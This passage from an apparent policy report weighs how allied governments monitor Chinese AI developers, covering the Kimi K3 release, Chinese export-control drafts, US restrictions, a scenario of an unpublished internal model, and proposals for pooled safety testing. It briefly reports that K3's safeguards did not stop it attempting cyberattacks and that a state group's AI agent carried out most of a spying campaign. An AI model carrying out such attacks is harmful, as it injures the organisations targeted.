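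### January 2025 and July 2026 compared

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Market reaction | 27 January: Nvidia down 17% | 17 July: Nvidia down 2.8% |
| First results from a safety institute | 30 September 2025, after 253 days | 23 July 2026, after 7 days |
| Earlier published tests of the developer's models | None known | CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 |
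| American estimate of the US lead beforehand | 6–18 months | 8 months |

Investors reacted faster in 2026 but less violently. OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026) reports that on 17 July share indexes fell 6.5% in Taipei, 4% in Tokyo and 3% in Shanghai. A JPMorgan analyst wrote of fears of a "DeepSeek 2.0" moment, according to *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻”？* (Bu, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. The article also lists rising oil prices and the chipmaker TSMC's unexpectedly large spending plans as causes. Reuters' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026) reports that American chip shares had already dropped 4.3% on 16 July, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Kimi K3.

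K3 had a clearer effect on Cadence, which sells chip-design software. According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, Cadence's shares fell more than 9% after Bloomberg reported that K3 had designed a working chip in 48 hours with free tools.

The political reaction was harsher than in 2025, when President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". On 20 July Axios reported that officials were again discussing ways to limit the use of Chinese models. Bessent threatened sanctions the next day (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). On 22 July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's best model (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). The test results came out on 23 July, after these reactions.

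### Had officials expected Kimi K3?

Governments had reason to expect something like K3. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), published three weeks before K3, describes the excitement over Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and a warning from leaders of the Five Eyes countries that AI could dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. It also calls China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. No public document shows that an official predicted K3's launch date or abilities.

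American estimates of the overall lead were reasonable before both releases. A week before R1, a senior official put the lead at 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). Tim Fist later estimated eight months, and in May 2026 CAISI also put DeepSeek's V4-Pro eight months behind. But a minister can't predict from an average lead which company will release the next strong model, or in which month.

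Chow (2026) wrote on 22 July in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, "to the surprise of many in Washington". Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model the article discussed. But Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

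The idea that China was only weeks behind probably came largely from one leaderboard. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 in a ranking of frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Fable 5 had come out 37 days earlier, so China was no more than about five weeks behind on this one skill. But K3 was far behind the best American models in the hacking tests published on 23 July. Its lead in frontend coding was as easy to misread as DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure had been.

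Governments had therefore fixed two of the problems that DeepSeek exposed, because they knew the developer and could test its model quickly. American companies were also watching for distillation and reporting what they found to Washington. The biggest remaining problem was the lack of early access.

Governments also could not agree on how Moonshot had built K3. A White House official said the company had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Allies had no public evidence to show who was right.

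### Are Chinese developers becoming less open?

Most of what allied governments know about Chinese models comes from what Chinese developers choose to publish. Some developers have started to withhold more. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro without the hacking skills of its internal version.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which held back the weights for two weeks, was a much smaller step. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes the model as downloadable in October, so the delay ended in an open release. Such a delay can even help foreign governments, because they can test the service before criminals can download the model and remove its safeguards.

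Chinese researchers may also be harder to meet. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The Information, an American technology publication, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek staff had been required to hand in their passports. Foreigners can still learn a lot by going to China, including things that satellite images would not show. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin describes how Chinese labs have reorganised around the chip shortage and spent a lot of engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips.

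Beijing has considered much stricter limits. RANE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's summary of a Reuters story, reports that officials met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open ones. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights while letting foreigners use the models as a service. To test the models under that arrangement, safety institutes would have had to send their secret test tasks to the developers' computers.

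The draft rules that the ministry published on 16 October, which cover 23 AI technologies, are milder. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that China could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. K3 is above the size threshold. But the rules wouldn't apply to models that are already open, and future open releases would get automatic licences, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. AI Safety in China (2026) described the controls in a headline as "not the end of open weight". Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December.

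The draft could still make private cooperation harder. Moonshot, for example, would probably need an export licence to give UK AISI a copy of its next large model a month before launch, because that would be neither an open release nor access through a service. Alibaba could face the same problem if the EU's AI Office asked for the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max.

### Why openness might last

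Chinese companies have practical reasons to keep publishing weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that open releases attract investors and talented staff. Open releases also help companies that are short of chips. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were available, other companies could host K3 and serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away.

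The Chinese state also benefits from open models. President Xi told the Shanghai AI conference in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that twenty-nine countries joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members. Free models are part of what China can offer these countries.

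These reasons could weaken. A company with plenty of chips would need other people's servers less, and a publicly traded one may want to charge for its best work. DW reported in July that Moonshot was planning to list in Hong Kong.

Safety could become another reason to publish less. China's 2025 safety framework warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its proposed remedy unsatisfying. Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, want a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models. Their plan, as summarised by AI Safety in China, would sort models into three levels by what they can do and how widely they could spread. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

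The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may adopt some kind of tiered system. This would be sensible policy, and many Western safety researchers would welcome it. But foreign governments would lose access to the most dangerous Chinese models first. A cyber agency would benefit if criminals couldn't download these models, but it would have to plan its defences against the Chinese state without having tested the models itself.

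Most Chinese models are still open for now, but the most important ones are the least open. Governments should probably plan on being able to download good Chinese models in 2027, but they shouldn't assume these will be China's best.

### American plans to restrict Chinese models

Washington could also reduce the supply of information. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, says that in July 2026 the administration was considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without formally banning them. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use the labs' technology.

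Supporters of restrictions have a reasonable security argument, since K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. On the other side, CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that many companies prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of turning trade and technology into weapons.

An American ban wouldn't stop UK AISI or criminals from downloading Chinese models. But allied governments get much of their information free from American researchers, hosting companies and security firms that use these models every day. If those groups stopped, allies would have to find more of the models' faults themselves. Chinese developers would also have less reason to publish weights if their largest group of paying customers couldn't use them. Analysts on the Trivium China Podcast already saw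 both the American and Chinese sides narrowing access.

### What if a developer stopped publishing?

Suppose a leading Chinese developer publishes nothing after January 2027. It finishes a new model in June and uses it only inside the company, to write code and help design the next model. Foreign governments would still learn something from each of their sources, but some of it would arrive very late.

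| Source | What it could still show | When |
|---|---|---|
| Direct channels | A serious accident, if Beijing reported it | Possibly never |
| Papers and filings | That the company had gone quiet; its spending, if it was listed | After several months |
| Model testing | What rival Chinese models could do | As rivals released them |
| US assessments | The same, plus licence records for chips rented abroad | Before or during training |
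| Chips and data centres | The most the company could have trained | Often before training began |
| Intelligence | Possibly the model's test scores | Within days, or never |
| American companies | Which skills the company was trying to copy | During training, if it still used their models |

Buildings and chips would give the earliest warning. Workers cleared the land at Horinger 20 months before its first AI building opened. If the developer rented chips in Malaysia, the American licence applications due by February 2027 might name it. Officials could then tell that the developer was able to train a much larger model than its last public one, but not whether it had done so.

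The lack of papers would itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. An analyst who followed the company's researchers could notice a similar gap within a few months. Spending would take longer to show up in the company's accounts. Hong Kong gives listed companies two months after June to publish their half-year results, so money spent in January might not appear until the end of August, as part of one large total. An unlisted company wouldn't have to publish these results.

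The EU's powers would probably help little with a model that nobody offered in Europe. Safety institutes could test rival Chinese models and assume that the silent company's model was at least as good, but this would only be a sensible guess.

Anthropic and OpenAI could also miss a Chinese advance. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the group's AI agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this because the hackers were using Anthropic's own model. If they had used a model on a private server in China, the first sign would have been the break-ins. The victims might have noticed that the attacks were unusually fast, but would have struggled to work out which model the hackers had used.

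Only intelligence could reveal the model's abilities soon after June. Without a good human source or intercepted test scores, governments might not learn of its abilities until the company released a product or somebody used the model in an attack. That could be a year later, and most allies would also have to wait for Washington to share what it knew.

Chinese developers are unlikely to go completely silent, because they need customers, investors and new staff. A company is more likely to publish a good model and keep a better one private, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. This is harder to notice than silence, because the company still publishes papers and testers are busy with the public model. A company less candid than Moonshot could do this without leaving any obvious clue.

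### Proposals for reform

After the DeepSeek shock, The Cipher Brief called for a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center in the United States. It would grow out of a small existing office under the Director of National Intelligence, combine secret and public information about foreign technology, and give the agencies one point of contact with industry. This would help with a developer that keeps quiet about its model, since only intelligence could reveal such a model early. But in January 2025 much of the information was already public and apparently failed to reach the people in charge, and a new office wouldn't ensure that busy officials read its reports. Allies also have reason to doubt that the centre would help them, because its purpose would be to protect American competitiveness and it might be slow to share findings that could help a French or Korean competitor.

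The same article proposes an annual public assessment of how countries compare in important technologies. Ministers would get one considered estimate instead of many conflicting ones, some given as percentages and others as months. But AI moves too fast for an annual report. A quarterly update with the test data attached would be more useful, and outsiders could check it. It would still have to leave out most of what the agencies knew about unreleased models, since publishing that could expose their sources.

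Allied governments could also hire more people who can read Chinese technical papers, company accounts and job advertisements. Ten specialists at an illustrative $150,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million, about 2% of UK AISI's budget. They would depend on material that China may stop publishing. That is a good reason to hire them soon, because only people who know what a company normally publishes will notice when it stops. They would also need somebody senior who wanted their reports, or their work could be overlooked, as the early reporting on DeepSeek was.

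Pooled testing would let smaller countries share the work. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that middle powers pool their AI capability regionally, and testing would be an easy place to start. One institute could test models for hacking skills, another for biology knowledge, and a third for how they behave in the members' languages. The strongest objection is that the best tests are secret, and Britain and the United States would contribute most of them and bear most of the risk of a leak. Sharing results without the tasks would reduce that risk, but the other members would then have to accept the scores without being able to check them.

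A pool could also spread mistakes like the one in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3, so at least two institutes should run each important test separately. Institutes should also keep their own records of how American models score, because they could lose access to those models. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners its two best models. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, and allied users, including governments, lost access without warning.

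Mutual recognition of test results is the most ambitious proposal, and it has some support in China. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new safety group at China's main AI standards body, called for exploring it in March 2026. Mutual recognition would let a British ministry accept a Chinese institute's results for a Chinese model without repeating the tests. If the institute had tested the model before release, Britain might also get some warning.

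But a government that recognises a result relies on a test it didn't run. The leaders of Zhou's group include officials from a police research institute and a state information-security centre, who would be under pressure to protect Chinese companies and secrets. CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February, but it usually publishes results without naming the models, so a British minister couldn't safely rely on them to buy one.

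A trial on a released open model would be much less risky. UK AISI and the Shanghai laboratory could agree on a harmless set of tasks, run them separately on the same weights and publish both scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the reason together. Britain could learn almost as much about the model alone, but comparing scores would help it judge how far to trust the laboratory's results. It would need to know that before relying on a Chinese test of a model it couldn't download.
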